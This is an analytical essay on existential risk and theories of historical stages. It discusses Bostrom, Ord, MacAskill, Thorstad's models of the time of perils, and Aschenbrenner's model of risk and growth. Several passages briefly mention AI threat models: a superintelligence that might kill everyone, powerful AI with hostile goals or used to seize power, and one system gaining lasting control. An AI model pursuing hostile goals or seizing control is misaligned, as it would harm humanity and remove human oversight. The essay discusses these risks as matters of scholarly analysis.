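The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by energy use, whereas Bostrom's idea of technological maturity concerns what they are able to do. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) calls a civilization technologically mature when its capabilities bring its economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Such a civilization could presumably settle other solar systems, redesign human biology and build minds far more intelligent than ours. It wouldn't have to do any of this to count as mature, as long as it could develop and deploy such technologies easily and quickly whenever it chose.

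Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes by how they relate to maturity.

| Class | Relation to technological maturity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching it | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches it | A stable world regime blocks new technology for good |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches it in a very bad way that nobody can put right | Machines without consciousness replace people |
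| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects, then loses them permanently | Hostile aliens attack |

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so people who turned themselves into a new species would not have gone extinct. He also does not count every extinction as a catastrophe. If a mature civilization fulfilled a reasonably large part of its potential and ended only when the universe ran down, he would call that an existential success.

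We would need to decide what makes a future good to call a mature civilization flawed or ruined, but not to tell whether humanity had died out or stopped short of maturity.

### Whether capabilities will keep growing

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposed the "technological completion conjecture", that unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Short-term choices would affect only when people obtain each capability. If governments stopped funding research on one kind of battery, for example, general progress in chemistry and manufacturing would still make that battery easier to build, until even a tiny effort was enough.

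Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to reach it but never do so, even though they continued other research, as would happen if everyone obeyed a permanent ban. The conjecture may be plausible, but it is very hard to test, because a capability that is missing at any particular date might still arrive later.

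This scheme assumes much less than a full stage theory does. It has a single subject, humanity, but no fixed order of stages, since a civilization could reach the same capabilities by many routes. Bostrom allows that if history ran again, invention might continue slowly without an Industrial Revolution. He also doesn't think humanity is certain to reach maturity, because it could die out first or stop trying. It is easy to tell that we haven't reached maturity yet, because we can't do most of what physics seems to allow.

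Bostrom avoids the word "progress" for the growth of technology because it implies that things are getting better. He uses the end state to measure failure, not to explain why anything happens, so this isn't the objectionable kind of teleology. But he still partly treats technological growth as improvement, because he counts a humanity that never reaches maturity as having failed, however well it lives.

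### Inventions as balls in an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. One example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have kept the method secret or confiscated all the glass. Bostrom points out that "we cannot un-invent", and he thinks humanity has avoided such a discovery through luck.

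Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably solve global problems together or stop small groups from doing terrible things, and a few people would destroy civilization if they could. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

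In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor treats technical change as essentially random, and that Bostrom concentrates on policing technologies after they appear. He proposes supplementing Bostrom's policies by mapping possible technologies in advance and steering research away from the dangerous ones. Popper's argument that nobody can state a future discovery today limits how complete such a map could be. But before anyone runs an experiment, a biologist can often see that it might produce a more contagious virus.

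The draws also affect one another. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that better vaccines or protective equipment could make an engineered virus much less dangerous. It argues that if every dangerous invention has an antidote, faster research on many fronts can reduce risk. This works only if the antidote arrives in time, and a virus can cross the world in weeks, while a new vaccine usually takes much longer to test and make. The essay also notes that Bostrom allows for some foresight by suggesting that the balls could have textures that hint at their colours.

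In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make a broader criticism of what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which they trace to Bostrom's early work. They say writers who take this approach often treat dangerous technologies as the product of nearly autonomous progress and neglect the political and economic reasons people build them. In the early Industrial Revolution, for instance, water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines, but factory owners adopted steam because they could put the engines in towns, where many people were desperate for work.

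Cremer and Kemp also argue that a 1976 convention against hostile uses of weather modification seems to have curtailed research on it. This is only modest evidence that bans work, because the military value of changing the weather was doubtful and states gave up little. Neither example refutes the completion conjecture, because the conjecture concerns the very long run. But both are evidence against the advice, often given alongside it, that trying to stop a technology is pointless. A ban that eventually fails could still give people several decades to prepare.

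### Why stopping short would be a catastrophe

Bostrom's argument that permanent stagnation would be a catastrophe starts from the premise that a mature civilization could do much more with the same matter and energy, and could obtain far more of both by settling space. It could therefore produce more of anything that people can produce, but whether it could create more value depends on what is valuable. Doubling the energy supply might double the number of happy people it could support, but it wouldn't double the loyalty of a friendship or the fairness of a court.

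The argument also assumes that a mature civilization would probably use its capabilities well, but Bostrom's own class of flawed realizations shows that it might not. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organization where MacAskill now works, describes a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. A civilization that stopped at our level of technology couldn't create suffering on that scale. Someone who thought such a future likely enough would have a reason to prefer stagnation.

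The argument also counts it as a loss when good lives never begin. Some philosophers disagree. Cremer and Kemp report that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. If she is right, we can't call stagnation a catastrophe merely because fewer people would be born. Bostrom's partial reply is that mature technology might let existing people live far longer, so they would lose something from stagnation too.

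The loss must also be permanent. Bostrom regards even a delay of several million years as brief, so a pause in development does little harm by his standards. He also says that the further ahead we look, the less likely a plateau is to last.

Finally, the loss from stagnation has to be large enough to be classed with extinction, and its size depends on which future we compare it with. Bostrom's most cautious estimate assumes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes about 10¹⁶ lives. A society that never left Earth could live all of them without reaching technological maturity, so the estimate gives us a reason to prevent extinction but not to count stagnation as a catastrophe.

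For that, Bostrom needs something like his much larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, most of them lived by minds running on computers across the accessible universe. A billion good years on Earth would contain a trillionth of a trillionth of a trillionth as many lives, which is almost nothing by comparison.

### The values in the definition

Cremer and Kemp argue that the techno-utopian approach rests on three views:

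- Transhumanism holds that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond present human limits.
- Total utilitarianism holds that we should make the total amount of well-being as large as possible, whoever has it.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, we should choose whatever we expect to be best for the long-run future.

Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three views. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp object to relying on one unusual outlook to decide which risks everybody should care about, though they say none of this shows the views are wrong.

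A defender can answer that Bostrom presents the utilitarian case as a simplified one and gives other reasons to prevent existential catastrophes, such as a possible duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. He also argues that we don't yet know what the best future would be, so we should keep our options open, and more powerful technology would give our descendants more options.

The duty to pass things on is a good reason to prevent extinction, but a weak reason to seek technological maturity. A farmer who wants her great-grandchildren to speak her language needs them to survive, but doesn't need them to settle other galaxies. The argument from options is stronger, though technology can also remove options, for instance by giving a government surveillance so good that nobody can ever overthrow it. Bostrom recognizes this danger, and wants better judgement, better coordination and uncorrupted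 values as well as greater capabilities. He adds that the order in which we acquire them may matter, since a civilization might not survive some technologies if it got them before it was wise enough. This is a reason to approach maturity carefully, and possibly to delay it.

### A contented society that stops

Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress. An example of the second would be a society in which, by 2300, everyone has enough to eat, good medical care and fair courts. Each generation votes against developing more powerful technology, and the society lasts until the Sun makes the Earth too hot to live on.

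In Bostrom's scheme, a society that survives but never reaches technological maturity is a case of permanent stagnation, however well its people live. Suppose a second society's people live exactly the same lives, but its libraries contain tested plans for every important technology, which they could build quickly. The second society is technologically mature. Whether it is a flawed realization depends on our values, so someone who cares most about justice and contentment could call it a success. But they would still have to classify the first society as a catastrophe, although it differs only in lacking plans that the second society never uses.

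Bostrom could reply that "existential catastrophe" is a technical term, and he does say that such catastrophes are not bad by definition. His general definition of existential risk also refers to threats to humanity's potential for "desirable" development, so people who think the contented society had the most desirable future available could say that it lost nothing. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean we can't conclude that a society has failed just because it never reached maturity.

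The example may also be less realistic than it looks. If the society votes every 25 years, it will vote 40 million times in a billion years. Even if each vote had only a one-in-a-million chance of favoring more technology, we would expect about 40 to do so. If a society never resumes development, it is therefore more likely that something prevents people from choosing it, such as a dictatorship or the loss of a vital resource. Those would be serious problems, but we can object to a dictatorship without believing that people ought to settle the galaxy.

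### Maxipok

Bostrom also proposes a rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole. They should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He distinguishes maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so the worst case is the same whatever we do, and under maximin we should enjoy ourselves as if extinction were imminent.

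Maxipok relies on the four classes, so taken literally it gives us as much reason to avoid the contented society as to avoid extinction. It also ignores differences between OK outcomes. Forethought illustrates this with a choice about whether to form a strong world government. The government would reduce the risk that terrorists kill everyone this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as civilization lasts. If a future in which we survive without it is worth 100, not forming the government has an expected value of 99 and forming it has an expected value of 95, but maxipok still recommends forming it.

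The rule works much better if nearly all futures are either extremely good or almost worthless. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. This is the closest he comes to an older stage theory, because he expects societies past a certain threshold to improve by themselves. Forethought replies that a permanent dictator might find out what is morally right and not care. Several groups might also divide up space and use their shares very differently, leaving the future as a whole neither excellent nor worthless.

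A commenter in a discussion headed *Against Maxipok* correctly objects that a rule of thumb can't be false, but it can still give bad advice. As the world government example shows, maxipok gives bad advice when protecting humanity from a small risk would make its whole future worse.

### Aiming for a good intermediate condition

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity should go through three phases. It would first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It would then begin the long reflection on what kind of future would be best, and only after that work to achieve its potential. Ord offers this as a plan and doesn't claim that any law of history will carry it out. The order is sensible because people who are safe can take their time.

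Ord leaves the question of what humanity's potential is to the long reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't tell what threatens that potential until we know what it is. They accept that almost everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, such as a nuclear winter, but other decisions on the way to safety would divide people. Someone who hopes science will defeat ageing may see a slowdown in research as a disaster, while others may think the research itself is the danger. Cremer and Kemp also ask who Ord means by "we" when he writes that we will have time to think once we have made humanity safe.

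This objection shows that people would have to do some of the reflecting before they were safe, so the phases can't be as separate as Ord's plan suggests. His advice to put off irreversible choices is still good. The plan also lacks a clear marker for the end of the first phase, because a century without a catastrophe might only mean people had been lucky.

MacAskill's recent proposal is less specific. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), he suggests aiming for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where to go. The long reflection is one version of such a society, but he thinks there may be others.

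MacAskill contrasts this with designing a utopia, which he thinks our descendants would probably find abhorrent. He also contrasts it with Popper's "piecemeal engineering", in which people deal with the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks superintelligence would bring many enormous problems at once, so people would need a way to decide between them. For example, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and safer.

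MacAskill describes a good intermediate society by adapting the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, he suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He also wants the society to keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values.

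The contented society wouldn't want more technological capability, so that item may not be useful for every goal a society could have. The list also doesn't settle MacAskill's question about AI, because wanting abundance is a reason to speed up and wanting low risk is a reason to slow down. He says the list is provisional, and he may be able to rank the items later.

MacAskill's proposal avoids most of the faults of the older theories. He doesn't say that humanity is bound to reach this condition or use any existing society as the model for it. But he still needs some way to tell whether a society is on track, and nobody has seen a society reach a near-best future, so we can't learn from past cases which conditions lead to one. We can study some of the items on his list separately, though. Historians can compare constitutions, for instance, to find out which ones made it easier for later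 generations to correct mistakes.

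## The claim that the period of danger will end

Sagan's "time of perils" has become the hypothesis that humanity's existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if we survive this period. This is a fairly modest stage claim, because it doesn't imply that we will get through the dangerous phase or that people in the safe phase will be any better than we are.

Macrostrategy depends on this claim more than on any other claim about stages. Preventing a catastrophe this century may secure a future of millions of years if the danger will soon pass, but otherwise it probably only postpones the end by a few centuries.

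The philosopher David Thorstad worked out how much difference this makes in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), which he later revised as *High risk, low reward*. The paper extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and starts from the high estimates of risk that many writers on the subject give. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction. Thorstad uses 20 per cent. He also counts future lives in full, so he disagrees with these writers' forecasts and not with their ethics.

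### If the danger stays the same

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. Adding up the centuries, each weighted by the chance that we survive it, gives the expected value of the future:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

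The whole future is worth only four centuries like this one if r is 20 per cent, and 999 if r is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later risks. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving gives us this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The project is therefore worth:

fr × v/r = fv

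The level of risk cancels out, so cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth raises our chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. Cutting a 2 per cent risk by a tenth raises it by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is then worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only as much as one century, because the risk would be just as high in the next.

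The pessimist's case for reducing risk is even weaker when equal cuts in percentage points are compared. Taking one point off a 20 per cent risk is worth 0.05v, a tenth of the value of taking one point off a 2 per cent risk. A project that lowered the risk in every century would do better, but not by much. At 20 per cent, permanently cutting the risk by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

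Growth in the value of each century could matter more. If people settled space in every direction, for example, the value of a century might grow with the cube of time. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 centuries, while the same cut in a 0.2 per cent risk would be worth about 75 million. Growth therefore raises the value of reducing risk far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists.

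### If the danger ends

The time of perils changes these results. Thorstad assumes that the risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops for good to a lower level, r_l. A civilization that has just reached safety has a future worth:

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l

This is the earlier formula with the lower risk in it. As before, the project raises our chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival now brings whatever we get from the perilous centuries, which is worth v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r on average. It also brings a chance of reaching V_SAFE. For that we have to survive the other N − 1 perilous centuries too, and our chance of doing so is (1 − r)^(N−1). Multiplying everything by fr gives the value of the project:

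fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE

Suppose that the danger lasts two centuries, with a risk of 20 per cent in each, and that the project cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. The gain within the perilous period is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64)v, or 0.036v. The gain from a better chance of reaching safety is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × V_SAFE, or 0.016 V_SAFE. If the later risk is 1 per cent a century, V_SAFE is 99v and the project is worth about 1.6v; if it is 0.01 per cent, V_SAFE is 9,999v and the project is worth about 160v.

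| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(The text of both versions of Thorstad's paper gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1 per cent. The formula and his own table give 16.)

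The project is worth a great deal only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. *High risk, low reward* illustrates why timing matters with the example of a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend, and can expect a long and happy life if she survives it. She should do a lot to improve her chances. If she faced the same daily risk for a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time she had. Similarly, humanity would have about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty centuries at a risk of 20 per cent per century.

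Pessimists also have to explain why the risk would fall at all. They think it is high because technology has given us new ways to destroy ourselves. Future technology will probably be more powerful still, which on its own is a reason to expect the risk to rise.

### Wisdom

Sagan thought we were in danger because we had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise", and Ord quotes him with approval. If a lack of wisdom causes the danger, becoming wiser would end it. Thorstad objects that neither explains much about what this would involve, why we should expect it soon, or how it would reduce the risk by so much. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. That may well happen, but a much bigger change would be needed for the risk to fall by a factor of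 2,000, from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent, as in the last row of Thorstad's table.

Nuclear weapons give some idea of how far risk would have to fall for the period of danger to end. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. This roughly sixfold cut is one of the greatest successes in controlling a dangerous technology, but the remaining warheads could still kill an enormous number of people.

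Ord answers that humanity as a whole could acquire "civilizational virtues", including prudence, patience, compassion, fairness and unity. A group can have virtues that its members lack. For instance, a parliament that must pass every constitutional change twice, with an election in between, may be more patient than any of its members. So we can't rule out a wiser humanity merely because individuals seem unlikely to improve.

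Thorstad examines two of these virtues. A united humanity would consider everyone's safety, while a single country mainly considers its own citizens. But a country with 5 per cent of the world's people would only be adding nineteen others for each person it already cares about, so he argues that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to it. (He writes that many countries are this large. In fact only India and China are, and for the United States the factor would be about 24.)

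This limits how much more a government would care about the risk, not how far the risk would fall. Suppose two rival states each run a dangerous weapons programme only because the other does. Uniting them would remove the reason for both programmes, even if nobody became more concerned about extinction. Unity could therefore reduce some risks by far more than a factor of twenty, and others, such as laboratory accidents, by much less.

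Thorstad accepts that commissioners for future generations and similar institutions have done some good, but he doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are, especially one that demanded great sacrifices for people in the far future. His doubt is reasonable if the risk to be reduced is already very small. But if the risk this century is 20 per cent, many voters' own children are in danger, and voters don't need much patience to care about that.

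Thorstad is right that the argument from wisdom lacks detail, and one way to add some would be to measure the gap between power and wisdom. The American sociologist William Ogburn proposed something similar in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that tools and machines usually change before the laws and customs that regulate their use, and called the delay "cultural lag". In one of his examples, machines were injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but an injured worker still had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. Most states introduced compensation without proof of fault only between 1911 and 1920, so the lag was about forty years.

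We can measure a lag of this kind if we can date both the technology and the adjustment to it, though the adjustment is usually harder to date. Nuclear weapons date from 1945. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The lag was 18 years, or 25, or has not ended, depending on what we count as adequate adjustment. People can also disagree about whether a lag exists. Employers in 1900, for example, might have denied that there was any lag in accident law.

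A short lag can also be more dangerous than a long one. Forty years of bad accident law ruined many families but couldn't have ended humanity, whereas a one-year delay in controlling a very contagious engineered virus might. Ogburn's idea could still help test the argument from wisdom. Researchers could choose a set of dangerous technologies, define in advance what would count as adjusting to each, and check whether the lags have shortened. If they have, that would support the hope that institutions are catching up, although Ogburn expected lags to accumulate as inventions came faster.

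### Wealth

One economic argument that the danger will end doesn't depend on people becoming wiser. Some economists think that pollution rises as a poor country industrializes, then falls once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about another car. They call this inverted U an environmental Kuznets curve. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) argues that existential risk might follow the same curve.

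In his model, workers and scientists produce either consumption goods, C, or safety goods, H, such as better locks on nuclear weapons or protection against laboratory leaks. The risk of catastrophe at any moment is:

k × C^ε ÷ H^β

Here k is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. If C and H both double, the risk is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). If ε is 0.1 larger than β, for example, the risk rises by about 7 per cent. Aschenbrenner calls the difference between ε and β a measure of "the fragility of the world".

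If society always devotes the same share of its effort to safety, the risk shrinks towards zero when β is larger than ε and grows without limit when ε is larger. But society can change that share. In one version of the formula Aschenbrenner uses for well-being, a year of life at consumption c is worth a constant minus 1/c. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 then adds 0.5, while doubling it from 10 to 20 adds only 0.05. As people become richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so it makes sense for them to shift effort into safety.

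If ε is only moderately larger than β, the risk rises at first, while people are still fairly poor, and later falls. This happens even if people care little about the far future, which answers part of Thorstad's objection about patience. But if ε is much larger than β and new discoveries quickly become harder to make, a catastrophe is unavoidable in the long run.

The chance that humanity never destroys itself depends on the total area under the risk curve over all time. If the area is 1, the chance is about 37 per cent. If the risk levels off at any constant above zero, the area is infinite and the chance is zero. Aschenbrenner's curve therefore has to keep falling toward zero, quickly enough for the area to be finite.

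*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers models in which richer societies give safety more priority over growth, and finds them consistent with data. Health spending fits this pattern, having risen from about 5 per cent of American national income in 1960 to about 18 per cent now. However, a country that pays to prevent extinction gets only a small part of the benefit, unlike a person who pays for their own heart surgery. Aschenbrenner's curve assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, and Thorstad points out that each country would prefer to leave the work to others.

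Rivalry makes this worse. A commenter in a discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people are. The Cold War supports this objection, since the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads while their citizens were becoming much richer.

Thorstad also doubts the model because most pessimists worry about engineered viruses and AI, whose risks grow with technology, rather than about consumption. In the model, technology is used to produce both consumption and safety, so Aschenbrenner's results might not hold if technology itself caused the risk. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* answers that ideas do no harm on paper, and that a civilization could know how to build nuclear weapons without ever building any. This is a good answer for weapons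 that need large factories and rare materials, but a much weaker one for a virus that a few people could make from published instructions, because causing a disaster would then take very little further production.

Spending more on safety won't always make us safer, because safety research can also be dangerous. For example, Ord and others are wary of developing technology to deflect asteroids, because people could use it to steer one towards the Earth.

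Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument among the best for the time of perils, and I think that is fair to it.

### Dangers that we face only once

Thorstad's models expose each century to the same risk again. Some dangers do work this way, and Bostrom calls them state risks because they last as long as we stay in a certain condition. For example, the longer we live with nuclear arsenals, the more likely someone is to use them. A transition risk comes from a change and ends when the change is over, as the risk of dying in surgery ends soon after the operation.

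*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the risk from AI is largely a transition risk. A superintelligence might kill everyone when it first appears, but if it doesn't, the danger may not return every century. The reply adds that some suspected dangers may not exist. In 1942, for instance, physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. This was either possible or impossible, so once the first bomb had gone off without igniting the atmosphere, later tests did not carry the same risk.

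The distinction also affects whether faster growth is dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up technology in general usually lowers total risk, because we spend less time at each dangerous level and become rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In a later version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high. Transition risks complicate this. In a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that doing the same dangerous experiments earlier leaves total risk unchanged, but crowding them together can increase it. Ten risky experiments in one year may be more dangerous than one a year for ten years, because nobody has time to learn from the early ones.

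Transition risks are a good reason to expect risk to fall, but perhaps not by much. Ord puts the risk from AI this century at one in ten. If that danger passed and the other risks in his estimate continued at about 8 per cent a century, humanity would last only another dozen centuries on average. New inventions could also bring new transitions. The danger from invention would end for good only if we ran out of dangerous things to invent, as we might at technological maturity. Even then, we would still have to live with everything already invented.

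### Advanced AI

Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the danger, saying it raises questions too difficult to settle in one paper. This is a large omission, because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate and the other technological solution Thorstad considers looks weak. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 a century. An engineered virus could travel to Mars with the colonists. Colonies around other stars would be much safer, but if they took 2,000 years to establish, the table gives at most 3v.

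*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors might neutralize the other existential risks. For example, automated laboratories could detect a new virus and design a treatment within days, and AI inspectors could check every weapons site continuously under a treaty. Because software can be copied exactly, a system of enforcement might also last far longer than any human institution has. If this worked, it could reduce the risk much further and faster than better parliaments or higher incomes would.

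Even if humanity survived the arrival of advanced AI, the risk might stay high, because rival governments with their own powerful systems could keep threatening one another. The argument that the danger will end therefore depends on one system, or a group of cooperating ones, gaining lasting control and using it well. So far its defenders have shown only that this is conceivable, and it is hard to say much more about a system nobody has built.

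That lasting control could also be a permanent dictatorship. If the dictatorship prevented extinction, Thorstad's formula would still give it an enormous value, because the formula counts every century we survive as worth v.

If AI is the main reason to expect safety, the long-term value of other work on existential risk depends on AI too. Preventing an engineered pandemic in 2040 would protect the people alive at the time in any case, but it would secure a future of millions of years only if AI, or something else, later made that future safe.

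### How confident we need to be

Thorstad first concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false", but in the revised paper he called the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that this isn't enough to dismiss the hypothesis, because even a 1 per cent chance of a very large gain can dominate the expected value.

This reply is strong by Thorstad's own formula. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century, a level at which humanity would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving another million years. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16,000v. Someone who gives this scenario a 1 per cent chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 per cent for ever, should value that reduction at about 160v. The scenario would contribute less than the constant-risk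 model only if its probability were below about one in 160,000.

Uncertainty about a constant risk has a similar effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses a British government review of climate change that assumed a 0.1 per cent annual chance of extinction. At that rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than one in 22,000. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the annual figure was at least ten times too high. If we consider 0.1 and 0.01 per cent equally likely, our chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the lower figure is correct.

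Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answers that a number like 1 per cent needs an argument. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Nobody should give that a 1 per cent chance just because the stakes would be high. There are countless strong claims about the distant future, and since most of them conflict with one another, most must have very low probabilities. The version of the time of perils that makes the future so valuable also combines several claims:

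- Existential risk this century is very high, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.
- It will fall quickly, within a few centuries.
- It will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000.
- It will stay low for a million years or more, with no exceptions.

He adds that defenders of the hypothesis lose some of the value they started with each time they fall back on a small probability, so they may be able to do this once but not a dozen times.

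In the comments, Chappell protests that his 1 per cent was meant to illustrate how expected value works, and that the time of carols is nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. Both points seem right. People want to survive and will work at it, whereas nobody is trying to bring about an eternity of carols. There are also partial reasons to expect risk to fall, including transition risks and rising wealth. But these make only some fall likely, not the fall to one in a million that the calculation needs. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will ensure our long-term survival. The reply was "Just my subjective judgement" when a reader asked why it wasn't 0.5 or 50 per cent.

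A gradual decline in risk might seem easier to defend than a sudden drop. One commenter on Chappell's essay objected that anyone who believes in a long future must assign absurdly low chances of extinction to later centuries. He then withdrew the objection, because each century we survive is evidence that the risk is lower than we feared. He calculated that the expected value of the future is infinite if the risk falls roughly in proportion to the number of centuries we have survived.

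That is correct, but the total grows very slowly. Suppose that the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after, and so on for the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable. If every century is worth v, the whole future is worth only about 58v, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.5v. That is fifteen times as much as under constant risk, but less than a hundredth of 160v. The same cut would be worth about a million v if the value of each century also grew, with the second worth 2v, the third 3v, and so on. Defenders of the time of perils therefore need evidence for either a steep fall in risk or large growth in value, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

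Thorstad has shown that a high risk of extinction doesn't by itself make reducing that risk astronomically valuable, and that the arguments from wisdom and wealth don't yet support the claim that the risk will fall by a factor of thousands. Chappell has shown that calling such a fall unlikely isn't enough to dismiss the astronomical value. Neither has established how unlikely such a fall is.

Large reductions in risk may be worth pursuing even if we don't know whether the period of danger will end. If the risk this century is 20 per cent, cutting it by a tenth, to 18 per cent, would save about 160 million lives in expectation, not counting anyone born later. Thorstad accepts that some projects may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

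The disagreement matters much more for tiny reductions. Roughly ten billion lives are lived in a century, so a project that cuts this century's risk by a trillionth is worth a hundredth of a life if the risk never falls. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century, the same project is worth about 1,600 lives. At 1 per cent confidence in that scenario, it is worth about 16 lives, and at one in 100,000, less than a thirtieth of a life. A donor choosing between this project and one certain to save a child from malaria has to decide which of those probabilities is closer to the truth.

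## The adolescence argument in AI governance

Thorstad and his critics disagree about whether the period of danger will end. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* assumes it can end well and sets out what companies and governments should do in the meantime. Amodei had been warning about catastrophic risks from AI for years (Fortune, 2026), and the essay combines those warnings into a single argument of about 20,000 words.

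### What Amodei argues

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared around 2027. The geniuses might have hostile goals. Terrorists might use them to make weapons, and a government or company might use them to seize power. They might put most people out of work, and the speed of change might cause unforeseen problems.

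Amodei thinks that if one company declines to build powerful AI, others will build it, because the method is simple and the rewards are enormous. He warns that our institutions may not be mature enough to handle it. But if we manage the dangers, we could reach what he calls adulthood, with most diseases cured and much less poverty. Since he thinks we can't avoid this transition, he concludes that we should try to get through it safely.

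The stage language appears mostly at the beginning and end. Amodei calls the transition "turbulent and inevitable", and near the end he imagines the same story playing out on "thousands of worlds", though he offers no evidence for it. On each world, a species learns to use tools, industrializes, survives nuclear weapons and then faces its "hardest and final challenge", machines that think.

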